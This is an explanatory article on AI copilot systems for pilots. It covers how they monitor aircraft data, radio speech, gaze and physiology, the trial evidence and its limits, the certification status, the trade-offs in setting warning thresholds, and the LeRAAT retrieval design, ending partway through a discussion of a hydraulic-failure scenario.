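# AI Copilots for Human Pilots: Help Under High Workload and Trust When No Checklist Fits

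## What an AI copilot does and when pilots need one

An AI copilot is software that advises a human pilot, or takes over some of the pilot's tasks, while the pilot stays in command of the aircraft. It uses machine learning, which means its developers train it on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. Some AI copilots search the aircraft's manuals during an emergency. Others watch for traffic through a camera, or answer the controller's radio calls and turn the aircraft onto a new heading. Developers design all of them for moments when a crew has more to do than it has time for. This help is easiest to judge when the problem is familiar and has a written procedure. It is much harder to judge when neither the people who wrote the procedures nor the software's developers foresaw the problem, which may be when a crew most wants help.

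### Two pilots and their workload

An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. On each flight they split the work into two roles that do not depend on rank. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft, works the radio, runs the checklists and calls out deviations in speed, height or course. Crews commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain stays in command in either role. Many light aircraft and some business jets fly with one pilot, who does both jobs.

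This arrangement leaves the pilots plenty of spare time in cruise, because most of the work comes near the ground. During take-off, the crew may have a second or two to decide whether to stop or continue after a failure. In the initial climb, the pilots retract the landing gear and flaps at the right speeds, follow the departure route and change radio frequencies, all while the aircraft is still low. During descent and approach, they must lose speed and height together so that the aircraft reaches the runway slow enough and correctly configured. If the runway changes late, they have to reprogram the flight computer while descending.

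A go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, reverses most of this within seconds. The pilots add thrust, raise the nose, retract flaps and gear, and then fly a route they had not expected to need. Airline pilots rarely go around, so they have less practice at it than at landing. An abnormal event can happen in any phase of flight and adds to the crew's existing work. Someone still has to fly the aircraft while the crew finds out what failed, works through a procedure, talks to the controller and the cabin crew, and decides where to land. Flying schools teach pilots to fly the aircraft first in such moments, then navigate, then communicate.

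Workload is the demand that tasks place on a pilot's attention and time, relative to what the pilot has available. The second half of that definition matters, because the same approach can be light work for a rested captain and heavy work for a tired newcomer. Researchers therefore tend to ask the pilot. The questionnaire they use most is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland of NASA's Ames Research Center published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the person's own view of how well the task went. Each runs from 0 to 100. In the full version the pilot also goes through the fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, and with ratings *r* the score is

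(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

If a pilot rates time pressure at 90 and picks it in all five of its paired comparisons, that scale adds 30 points to the total. Many studies skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, in which the same 90 adds only 15, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

The index has two limits as a way to judge AI copilots. Pilots usually fill it in after a scenario, so a single score covers several minutes and can hide a half-minute peak. Useful help also does not always lower the score. *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, a 2025 review of cockpit assistants by Causse, Imbert and colleagues, describes a test of HARVIS, a system that suggests a go-around when an approach strays outside limits set by expert pilots. Seven professional pilots flew approaches in an Airbus A320 simulator with and without it. With HARVIS, they made more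 accurate go-around decisions and made them sooner, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly. With only seven pilots, a modest drop could easily have gone undetected. Still, better decisions at the same workload would be worth having, and measuring workload alone would not have revealed them.

### Checklists, and the foresight behind them

Crews already have help for busy moments, mostly in the form of written checklists. Normal checklists are for routine tasks on every flight. Pilots generally set the switches from habit, then read the list to catch anything they missed. Abnormal checklists are for particular failures or emergencies, and the crew reads each step before doing it. Airline pilots find these procedures in a quick reference handbook or on a cockpit display, and light aircraft pilots find them in the pilot's operating handbook (POH), the manufacturer's manual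 for that aircraft type.

Some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist, so pilots memorize the first actions, which they call memory items. When cabin pressure fails at altitude, for example, both pilots put on oxygen masks before either looks for a checklist.

Modern airliners show the alarm and the procedure together on a central alert display. Airbus calls its version the Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM). Computers compare signals from all over the aircraft with conditions that engineers defined in advance. When the signals match one, the display shows the name of the failure with the required steps beneath it. If several failures occur together, it ranks them by urgency. Steps disappear from the list when the aircraft can sense that the crew has completed them. Boeing's alert display works in a similar way, and on newer types it links to an electronic checklist.

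All of these aids depend on someone having foreseen the situation. A normal checklist is written for an aircraft in an ordinary state. Memory items exist only for emergencies that somebody judged likely and urgent enough to drill. For each ECAM message, an engineer had to imagine the failure, choose the signals that identify it, and write steps on the assumption that most of the remaining systems still work. A faulty sensor or damage that disables several systems at once can make that logic fail. The crew may then face a procedure whose assumptions no longer hold, or several procedures that conflict, and in some accidents no checklist has fitted the failures. An unanticipated situation, also called an edge case, is one in which no procedure exists or the assumptions behind the existing ones do not hold.

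A crew might want an AI copilot for two different things. It could help them find the right page of the manual faster, which developers can test against the manual. It could also help them reason through a situation the manual doesn't cover, but developers then have no manual to test its help against.

### How an AI copilot differs from an autopilot

An autopilot follows modes that the pilot selects. It holds a heading, climbs to a set altitude, follows a stored route or tracks a radio beam down to the runway. The pilot judges whether the chosen mode suits the circumstances. Causse and colleagues distinguish conventional automation, which runs predefined functions by fixed logic with little information about context, from a digital assistant, which adjusts its help to the situation and the user's state.

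An AI copilot has to work with a pilot who is awake and may disagree with it. It may do far less on its own than Safety Autoland, a system on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO single-engine turboprop, so the amount of flying a system does is a poor guide to whether it is an AI copilot. Safety Autoland can choose an airport, calculate a route, communicate with air traffic control, land and shut down the engine. AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have certified it. But its main purpose is to land the aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated, so it has no working crew to advise, and AVweb's account mentions no machine learning.

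Current systems offer four functions, often in combination. The first is monitoring. The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant, an experimental system in the review by Causse and colleagues, compares a pilot's gaze with the scanning patterns of sixteen experienced airline pilots. If the pilot has not looked at the airspeed for too long, the system plays a voice prompt to check it. Other systems, such as camera-based traffic detectors, monitor the world outside the aircraft.

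An AI copilot can search documents to find the page a pilot needs. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and contingency procedures and returns guidance within seconds. US Air Force test pilot students have tried it in flight.

Decision-advice software compares options or questions a choice the pilot has made. Kairós Aeroespacial has built FOR-DEC AI to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning and leaves the decision with the pilot. A research prototype called the Cognitive Shadow learns from a pilot's past choices to predict whether that pilot would continue an unstable approach or go around, and it issues an alert when the actual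 choice differs from the prediction. Causse and colleagues describe a trial in which models of three individual pilots predicted those pilots' decisions with about 89 percent accuracy. This figure measures agreement with the pilots' habits, which is useful only as far as the habits are sound and the situation resembles those in which the pilots formed them.

In task sharing, the software does part of the work. The Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin Labs, interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and produces the replies. It can also turn an instruction about heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the flight controls, according to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*. A reporter flew with the system for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* (2026). A mock controller gave the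 instructions, and the aircraft began its turn when the test pilot said "Authorize". A mistake in task sharing affects the flight path sooner than a mistake in a document search, where the pilot still has to read the answer and act on it.

The idea is about forty years old. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force began the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems (programs that apply rules written down from specialists' knowledge) meant to help a fighter pilot assess threats and plan a mission. In the 1990s the experimental assistant CASSY inferred what the pilot intended and compared the pilot's actions with what the situation required. If they didn't match, it issued an alert or proposed a correction. Its successor CAMA, the Crew Assistant for Military Aircraft, also took tactical threats into account. By 2003 researchers on the COGPIT project had proposed an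 assistant that would also monitor the pilot's mental state and could take control for a time. Recent designs use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces answers, plans or commands in language. The review by Causse and colleagues includes one from 2025, AdaptiveCoPilot, which changes the form and amount of its guidance according to workload readings from a sensor that tracks blood oxygen in the brain. Eight licensed pilots tried it on preflight procedures in virtual reality and finished their tasks faster. This change to language models matters in unanticipated situations because an expert system can't help where nobody wrote a rule, while a language model will usually produce an answer, whether or not that answer is well founded.

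### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the pilot's willingness to rely on the system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Researchers can study trust by asking pilots or by watching what they do with the advice. They have to test the advice itself, in conditions like those in which a crew would use it, to establish trustworthiness. Pilots can trust a system too much or too little. They may rely on a fluent answer that is wrong, or switch off a trustworthy warning system after too many false alarms.

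People in the industry often use "trust" to mean both trust and trustworthiness. Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, told CNN that the company's work was about "putting AI alongside human pilots and building trust". Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory behind the iPad assistant, was more careful in the same report. He considers the newer systems promising for safety, but said the industry still has a long way to go in making the technology robust and building the trust needed for people to accept it. Only making the technology robust makes a system more trustworthy, and crews would be worse off than before if a company built trust without doing so.

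The distinction also matters in an argument about jobs. Causse and colleagues note that digital assistants could make reduced-crew operations possible, in which one pilot would be at the controls for part or all of an airline flight. George makes a safety argument, saying that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents. But a count of accidents leaves out the flights on which a pilot caught a fault in time, so the figure cannot show what removing a pilot would do. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told CNN that technology can improve safety but will never replace two well-trained and rested pilots on the flight deck. His union represents more than 79,000 pilots and has an obvious interest in the matter, as Merlin does on the other side.

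### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Merlin has gone furthest in public with task sharing. The company told CNN that it had completed hundreds of test flights. *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) reports that its system landed a Cessna Caravan at the Oshkosh air show in July 2026. In August, New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, working with the FAA, completed the third of its software reviews for the system's flight control computer and radio communication system. That review examined whether Merlin had tested the software against requirements set earlier. For the machine learning in the radio system, Merlin and the regulator have so far agreed on what evidence the company must provide. Ryan says explicitly that none of this amounts to final certification. Merlin also aims to go beyond an AI copilot to autonomous operation from take-off to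 touchdown.

Merlin's military work is at an earlier stage than the reported contract value suggests. CNN mentioned an Air Force contract worth more than $100 million for C-130 transports. AVweb's *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* describes what appears to be the same contract, but places it with US Special Operations Command and gives its maximum value as $105 million. The latest order is for $8.9 million. Merlin has not yet installed the equipment in a C-130J and has given no date for flight demonstrations.

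The airliner maker Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI on 28 May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists help for pilots among the first aims. Airbus (2026) is more cautious in its own announcement. It lists automating technical documents among the possible areas of work, some of which have begun, but speaks only of "exploring" AI models on board aircraft, with automatic object recognition as the example.

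General aviation, which covers private and most other non-airline flying, has more products. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, including software that AI helped to program. He found some products for general aviation already on the market. SyberPilot, an assistant SyberJet plans for its light jets, is years away, with avionics flight tests from 2027 and first deliveries in 2032, according to AVweb's *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*.

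No regulator appears to have certified a learned copilot for airline use. The product that seemed closest to any certificate for machine learning in the cockpit is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft, a much more modest job than a copilot's. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025, but by June 2025 AIN (2025) was giving the end of that year, with two of four audits complete. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, stated that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. Its article is undated but was written while the FAA and EASA were still working on PilotEye's certification. Merlin's application, the other prominent one, falls under Part 23, the rules for small aeroplanes, so even a final certificate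 would not cover an airliner.

Part of the delay comes from the way regulators approve aviation software. Developers must link each function to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that a trained model's behaviour comes from data, so regulators must assess the data and training methods as well as the program. They also want to know how the model performs in rare weather or after unusual failures, which its training data may barely include, because high average accuracy does not show this.

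The rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comment closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The FAA is working on its own guidance, and *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), a paper comparing the two regulators, found that their policies and verification methods still differed. A manufacturer that wants to sell the same AI copilot in Europe and the United States may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

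## How the system reads the flight and the pilot, and decides when to speak

An AI copilot can draw on data from the aircraft, speech on the radio, the pilot's gaze and signals from the pilot's body. None of these directly shows what the crew needs, so the software has to infer it. If it infers wrongly and prompts a crew that has not asked for help, it also uses up the pilots' attention, possibly when they have none to spare.

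### Aircraft data and the unstable approach

Aircraft data are the easiest input to use because the aircraft's computers already produce them. They include speed, height, rate of descent, pitch, roll, thrust, the positions of the flaps and landing gear, and the alerts on the cockpit display. A simple monitor compares each value with a limit, while a learned model can combine many values to estimate what the aircraft will be doing a minute later.

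Landing is a good place to try such forecasts because airlines have written criteria for a sound approach. By a set height, which pilots call the gate, the aircraft should be on the right path and at the right speed, with flaps and gear set for landing. Otherwise the approach is unstable and the crew should go around. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66 percent of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997.

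The European research project SafeTeam built an assistant to warn crews before they reach the gate. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and what happened when airline pilots tried it. In the trial, the gate was 1,000 feet above the airfield, and from there on the speed had to stay between 5 knots below and 10 knots above the reference landing speed.

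The developers trained the assistant's model on recorded flights of Airbus A320-family aircraft. When the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway, the model calculates the probability that the approach will be stable. It uses the aircraft's speed, height, mass and flap setting, the wind, and how much pitch and roll have varied. It also uses the autopilot's status and the number of holding patterns flown as rough signs of how the crew is coping. If the probability falls below a threshold, the word STABILIZE appears in yellow on the pilot's main flight display.

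On airline flights held out for testing, 85 percent of the model's warnings were correct (its precision), but it warned of only 53 percent of the approaches that became unstable (its recall).

Recall fell to 24 percent when the researchers tested the model in a simulator of the Dornier 728, a shorter and lighter jet than the A320. They used the simulator's autopilot to re-fly 88 unstable approaches from an airline that had supplied no training data, and the model flagged 21. They could not tell whether the new airline, the airport or the simulated aircraft caused the drop. To compensate, they added 8 knots to the airspeed signal and set the system to warn whenever the model put the chance of a stable approach below 95 percent.

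Five pilots from three airlines then flew the simulator, with and without the assistant. The researchers analysed 24 approaches, of which eight were unstable, seven because the aircraft was too fast. The model gave each approach at least a 94 percent chance of being stable. Its estimate fell below the threshold twice, once on an unstable approach and once on a stable one, so precision was 50 percent and recall 12.5 percent. These counts are too small to establish an accuracy rate, but there is no sign in them that the adjustments had solved the problem.

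SafeTeam rates the assistant at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, even though the prototype missed seven of eight unstable approaches. That level requires only a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment.

The inputs that most influence the model can also look odd to a pilot. In a sample output from Beller and colleagues, the most influential input was the altimeter's air pressure setting, ahead of airspeed, and the calendar date was among the top five. Air pressure and date may have correlated with instability in the training flights, perhaps through the weather, but a crew can't correct either. The pilots wanted the assistant to name a parameter they could change. One doubted that an opaque classifier could do better than a direct calculation of the aircraft's energy and drag.

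Aircraft data also don't show why the crew is flying as it is. Pilots in the trial said that controllers often ask them to hold 170 knots until 4 miles from the runway, to keep traffic evenly spaced. One airline's manual allows crews to stabilise their speed later in that case. Software cannot determine from airspeed alone whether a crew is following an instruction or has forgotten to slow down, so it also needs the radio communications.

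### Speech from air traffic control

To use a controller's instruction, software must first transcribe the radio call. Next, it must work out whether the call is for this aircraft, what kind of instruction it contains and what value goes with it. It can then compare the instruction with the pilot's reply and with the heading, altitude or speed the crew selects.

An error at any of these stages may produce a plausible result. If the software mistakes one digit, a clearance to 4,000 feet becomes a clearance to 5,000 feet. If it confuses two similar call signs, it can remind the crew to carry out another aircraft's turn. If two people transmit at once, it may pick up only half a sentence. The Merlin flight that CNN described used a mock controller, so it gives little evidence of how well such software would work on a crowded frequency. However, the pilot had to authorise the turn, which provided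 a chance to catch a misheard instruction.

Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant, within JARVIS, an EU-funded project that is also building assistants for controllers and airports. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA follows the pilot's spoken radio exchanges with the controller and helps with the resulting instructions and clearances. In cruise, it helps the pilot stay aware of the situation and make decisions about the rest of the flight. Later, it helps prepare the arrival and landing.

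The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025. Each pilot faced three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without it (DLR, 2025). The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and measured their workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Afterwards, they asked the pilots how they had used the system and how much they trusted it. One aim was to learn how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

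This trial is larger than most in the field, and flying each situation both ways lets the researchers compare pilots with themselves. Pilots may do better the second time they meet a situation, so the order matters, but DLR's announcement does not give it. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's information service for research projects, also reports that the team was still evaluating the data when the trial ended. As of early October 2026, the partners do not appear to have published any results, so the trial is not yet evidence that AIR-DA helps.

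The results will be relevant to crew size as well as workload. In CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, JARVIS coordinator Stefano Riverso says the project's assistants "don't replace humans". But the project summary on CORDIS describes AIR-DA as a way to enable reduced-crew and single-pilot operations. The digital co-pilot in DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* is intended for the same purpose.

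### The pilot's gaze

Radio and aircraft data show what the crew has heard and done, and an eye tracker shows where a pilot is looking. Its cameras record fixations, the short pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. Software matches each fixation to an instrument and calculates how long it has been since the pilot last looked at that instrument.

The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) bases its voice prompts on how those intervals compare with those of sixteen reference pilots, who flew simulated approaches and landings. Causse and colleagues report that five professional pilots who tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator looked more at speed, vertical speed and heading. Workload and speed errors rose slightly in easier scenarios, while heading accuracy and situation awareness tended to improve in harder ones. Five pilots are too few to establish either pattern, but prompts could plausibly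 be a nuisance to people who are already coping.

FETA's inference about what a pilot knows can be wrong. A pilot may look at the airspeed without taking it in, which happens easily under stress, or may know the speed without looking because a colleague has just called it out. Sixteen good pilots show one sound way of scanning the instruments, but a different scan isn't necessarily a mistake.

Schwerd and Schulte addressed the false alarms in 2024 by adding flight data. Their system alerts the pilot only if the lapse in attention matters for the state of the aircraft, and Causse and colleagues report that this cut unnecessary alerts substantially while still catching inadequate monitoring. HARVIS, the go-around assistant, similarly directs the pilot's eyes to a neglected instrument only if its reading is abnormal. This delays the warning until the reading has become abnormal.

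Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried a different comparison in Air-Guardian, which they presented in 2023. A neural network produces steering commands from an image of the view ahead, and a saliency map shows which parts of the image most affected those commands. The software compares this map with the pilot's gaze and intervenes only if the two diverge. The team tested the system with a simulated aeroplane and a small quadcopter drone. But a mismatch shows only that the pilot and the network are responding to different things. The pilot might be distracted, or might have noticed something the network was never trained to recognise.

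Gaze may also indicate how busy a pilot is. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* suggests that an assistant could take over the radio if the pilot's gaze became too fixed on the flight controls. The study used a low-fidelity desktop simulator. In a real cockpit, the pilot might be staring because the controls need attention, and an assistant that suddenly took over the radio would then add to the confusion.

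### Signals from the brain and body

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Middleton and colleagues, 2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Classifiers use the readings to estimate the load on working memory, perception and attention, and label each as too low, suitable or too high. A language model then receives the labels, a record of what the pilot is doing, and 28 rules for adapting the guidance.

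In the virtual preflight check, the system can guide the pilot with pop-up text, speech, or a ghostly hand that points to the next switch. When the pilot's workload is too high, it relies mainly on visual cues and gives only essential commands. When the workload is too low, it adds text, speech and background detail to keep the pilot engaged. It sends information about a step if the pilot makes an error or does nothing for 20 seconds.

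Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which brain activity rose with workload until people reached their capacity, then fell as their performance broke down. A weak signal can therefore come from a pilot who has too little to do or from one who is overwhelmed. The system's rules for these two states are opposite, so if the classifier mistakes overload for underload, the system will give more text and speech to a pilot who already cannot keep up.

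In the eight-pilot trial, the researchers compared the system with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random. The random condition helps separate the value of adapting to the pilot from the value of varying the guidance. Pilots using AdaptiveCoPilot finished sooner and more often had a suitable load on working memory and perception. The abstract lists no such gain for attention, the third thing the system measured. The researchers used workload both to steer the system and to judge it, so faster completion is the more independent result. The task was a preflight check, which takes place on the ground, where a pilot can stop and think.

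The rules may not suit a pilot in flight. The overload rules favour visual cues, but the expert pilots Wen and colleagues interviewed said that repeated visual cues could distract an experienced crew during take-off, when a short spoken prompt is often enough. On a busy approach, speech competes with the radio and visual cues compete with the instruments, so the better channel may depend as much on what the pilot is doing as on the pilot's workload.

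Other systems measure the body without trying to classify thought. FOCUS, an assistant for acute stress, displays the pilot's heart activity and slowly varies the cockpit lighting to encourage a ten-second breathing cycle. A wristband adds a gentle pulse at 60 beats per minute. Causse and colleagues report that five pilots liked the system in an A320 simulator. It does not yet detect startle automatically. Detection will not be simple, because a fast heartbeat alone does not show whether a pilot is frightened, exerting effort or affected by caffeine.

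Pilots also have to agree to wear the sensors. Anneke Hamann, who measures pilots' mental and physical state at DLR, says acceptance rises when sensors are easy to put on and do not restrict movement. She also expects clear rules to be necessary once such systems are in real aircraft. Pilots who suspect that the airline will review every moment of overload have good reason not to wear the sensors.

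### The cost of a missed warning

A developer has to decide how sure the system must be before it interrupts. Suppose an airline flies 1,000 approaches, of which 60 will be unstable at the gate. A system as accurate as SafeTeam's model was on airline data would warn the crew on 32 of those 60 and miss 28, nearly half. It would also give about six needless warnings on the 940 good approaches.

The developer could lower the warning threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 54 of the 60, but also warns on 94 of the 940 good approaches. The airline gets 22 more correct warnings and 88 more false ones. The change is worthwhile if a missed warning does more than four times as much harm as a needless one. That condition seems easy to meet on final approach, because an unstable landing can end off the runway.

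The sensitive setting can protect fewer flights than the quieter one if pilots start ignoring warnings. At the sensitive setting, 94 of the 148 warnings are false. If crews come to act on only half of all warnings, they will respond to 27 of the 54 unstable approaches the system detects. At the quieter setting, crews who act on every warning will respond to 32. To match that, crews using the sensitive setting would have to keep acting on about 59 percent of warnings.

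The choice of threshold has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the approach will be unstable, *B* the harm that a warning would prevent, and *C* the cost of a needless interruption. A warning is worth giving when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a needless one, the system should warn at any probability above 10 percent. SafeTeam's threshold of 5 percent would imply a ratio of nineteen to one, although Beller and colleagues chose it to make up for low recall, not by weighing these harms. The rule works only if the probabilities are realistic. In the simulator, the model's estimated chance of instability never exceeded 6 percent, although a third of the approaches were unstable.

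Pilots may also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. In the SafeTeam trial, they rated their situation awareness at 9.56 out of 11 with the assistant on and 8.19 with it off, a statistically significant difference. These ratings come from four pilots on 12 assisted approaches, and the warning could have appeared on at most two of them. Knowing the assistant was on may have prompted pilots to watch the approach more closely. They may also have been reassured when no warning appeared, which would have been a mistake because seven of the 22 approaches that the model did not flag were unstable, about the same share as among all 24.

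### Four miles or six

Even a correct warning must arrive early enough for the crew to act on it. On a standard glide path, the 1,000-foot gate is about 3 miles from the runway. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers the mile between SafeTeam's warning point and the gate in 24 seconds. In that time the pilot has to notice the message, identify the problem, extend flaps or reduce thrust, and wait for a heavy aircraft to slow down. One pilot said that the general word STABILIZE caused a three-second delay because it did not specify which value to correct.

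Pilots said the warning at 4 miles served more to prepare them for a go-around. One asked for it at 6 miles, which would allow 72 seconds at the same speed. But an earlier forecast is based on less of the approach, and Beller and colleagues accept that moving the warning may lower precision. Pilots also proposed two stages, with an advisory at about 6 miles, while they can still correct the approach, and a firm instruction to go around near 1,000 feet. This fits the threshold rule, because an early warning can save the approach, but by the gate the remaining benefit comes from abandoning it.

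A late message that sounds like a request to correct the approach could discourage a go-around. One pilot said it might trigger the thought "I can still make it". The same pilot worried that a false alarm under high workload could make the crew search for a fault that does not exist and let another value drift out of limits.

We do not yet know whether the assistant makes pilots more likely to go around. The summary of the SafeTeam study claims evidence of a safety benefit, especially in go-around compliance (breaking off unstable approaches as the rules require), but Beller and colleagues say in the detailed discussion that the numbers were too small to analyse. Pilots went around on only one of the eight unstable approaches, the one the model had flagged. The pilot said he was already forming the decision and the warning helped him carry it out. On the other seven, the model raised no alert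 and the pilots continued. These results are consistent with the warning being a useful prompt, but they include only one go-around by one pilot.

### Prompting the crew or waiting for a question

A system that speaks unprompted can catch what a crew has missed. FETA can redirect a pilot who has forgotten the airspeed, and SafeTeam's assistant can warn one who does not realise how fast the aircraft is. But the pilot has to stop, understand the message and check it. A spoken prompt may also talk over a controller's call, a problem that FETA's evaluation identified. In the SafeTeam trial, average workload was 7.85 out of 20 with the assistant and 6.51 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the assistant increased or reduced workload.

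An assistant that waits to be asked leaves the timing to the pilot. The Stanford iPad assistant that FlightGlobal describes takes a few seconds to search, but the pilot must first recognise the problem and put it into words. A pilot flying alone, by hand, in cloud may have no attention left to ask a question, and a pilot who hasn't noticed the problem won't ask one. On-request help therefore suits a crew that can divide the work, with the pilot monitoring asking the question while the other flies.

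A system can also wait before offering help. AdaptiveCoPilot waits until the pilot has done nothing for 20 seconds, which is unobtrusive on the ground. On final approach at 150 knots, the aircraft would travel more than eight-tenths of a nautical mile in 20 seconds, most of the distance between SafeTeam's warning point and the gate. The delay would have to get shorter as the aircraft approached the runway.

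Both arrangements become harder to use in an unanticipated situation. To prompt a crew usefully, software needs a standard for what should be happening, such as a checklist step, a safe speed range or an expert's scan, and that standard may no longer apply. If blocked sensors make the airspeed reading false, pilots learn to ignore it and fly by known pitch and thrust settings. A gaze monitor built on ordinary landings would detect that they had stopped looking at the airspeed and prompt them to check it. Adding flight data would not prevent this false alarm, because the data would come from the same blocked sensors. An assistant that responds only to questions would not interrupt the crew, but its answers would be no better than their description of the problem and the documents or training behind the software.

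## Training the copilot and tying its answers to aircraft documents

A general-purpose language model can answer many questions about flying, but not reliably enough to advise a crew from its training alone. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models on aviation operations, and the best general-purpose model answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with an informal reference of about 95 percent for human experts. A model's wrong answers are also as fluent as its right ones. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if neither the model's sources nor the facts support it. In a cockpit, a hallucination might be a speed that appears in no manual or a step from another aircraft's checklist.

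Developers turn such a model into a cockpit adviser in two main ways. They can train it further on aviation material, or they can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from the aircraft's manuals and gives them to the model before it answers.

### From an alert to an answer

The Stanford laboratory behind the iPad assistant published a detailed example of retrieval in March 2025. Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, connected OpenAI's model GPT-4o to the flight simulator X-Plane and set it up to advise the crew of an Airbus A320neo. (For the system in Stanford's later flight trials, Hickman (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, uses the comparison of an advanced "Ctrl + F", the keyboard shortcut for searching a document.)

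Most of the preparation happens before the flight. Software converts the manual from PDF to plain text and cuts it into short chunks that overlap, so a sentence near a boundary can appear in two chunks. A second OpenAI model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory has made the code public in the *LeRAAT* repository under its account, sisl. In the sample run there, one A320 manual becomes 1,623 chunks.

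In flight, LeRAAT normally waits in a state called Armed. It switches to Active and starts a search when the pilot presses a button or when the aircraft issues a master warning or master caution, the two general alarms that alert the crew to a fault. If the pilot types a question, the system enters a third state, Interactive, and keeps a record of the conversation so that the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

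Once something has triggered the system, the simulator sends the flight data and all the ECAM alerts to a relay server, which converts them into a form the model can read. The server also looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports. The conversion can introduce its own errors. The sample message in the repository gives the aircraft's elevation as 3,482 with no unit. X-Plane reports elevation in metres, so the aircraft was at about 11,400 feet, but a model could easily interpret the number as feet.

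Next, the server turns the alerts and flight conditions into a vector of their own and looks for the ten closest chunks. Schlichting and colleagues do not print the formula they use for closeness. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a query vector *q* and a chunk vector *d* is

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where ‖*q*‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and the query was (0.6, 0.8). A chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 and a chunk at (1, 0) would score 0.6, so the first would rank higher. Real vectors have more than a thousand entries. OpenAI scales its vectors to length 1, which means that ranking chunks by straight-line distance gives the same order, since the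 squared distance is then 2 − 2 sim(*q*, *d*).

The server puts ten of the manual's 1,623 chunks, about 0.6 percent of the manual, into the prompt with the flight data, alerts and airport information, and the model writes an answer. A second call to the model shortens that answer, and the pilot sees only the short version.

### Two failed pumps on final approach

One of the two scenarios that Schlichting and colleagues describe takes place on final approach to Seattle-Tacoma in poor weather. The crew gets a master warning and an indication that two hydraulic pumps have failed. Hydraulic pressure moves the control surfaces and works the brakes, so both become less effective. The warning automatically activates LeRAAT, which receives the alerts, retrieves document passages and advises the pilot to continue the landing. Its stated reason is that more systems may fail if the flight goes on longer.

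Schlichting and colleagues don't give enough detail to judge this advice. They don't say which pumps failed, which matters because an A320 has three hydraulic systems, and losing two pumps from one is less serious than losing pumps from two. Weaker brakes lengthen the landing, so a crew would want to compare the new landing distance with the runway before committing to it. The paper also doesn't show the ten passages behind the advice, so readers can't tell whether the forecast of further failures came from the manual or from GPT-4o's general knowledge. A pilot who saw only the advice couldn't tell either, and would have very little time to find out.

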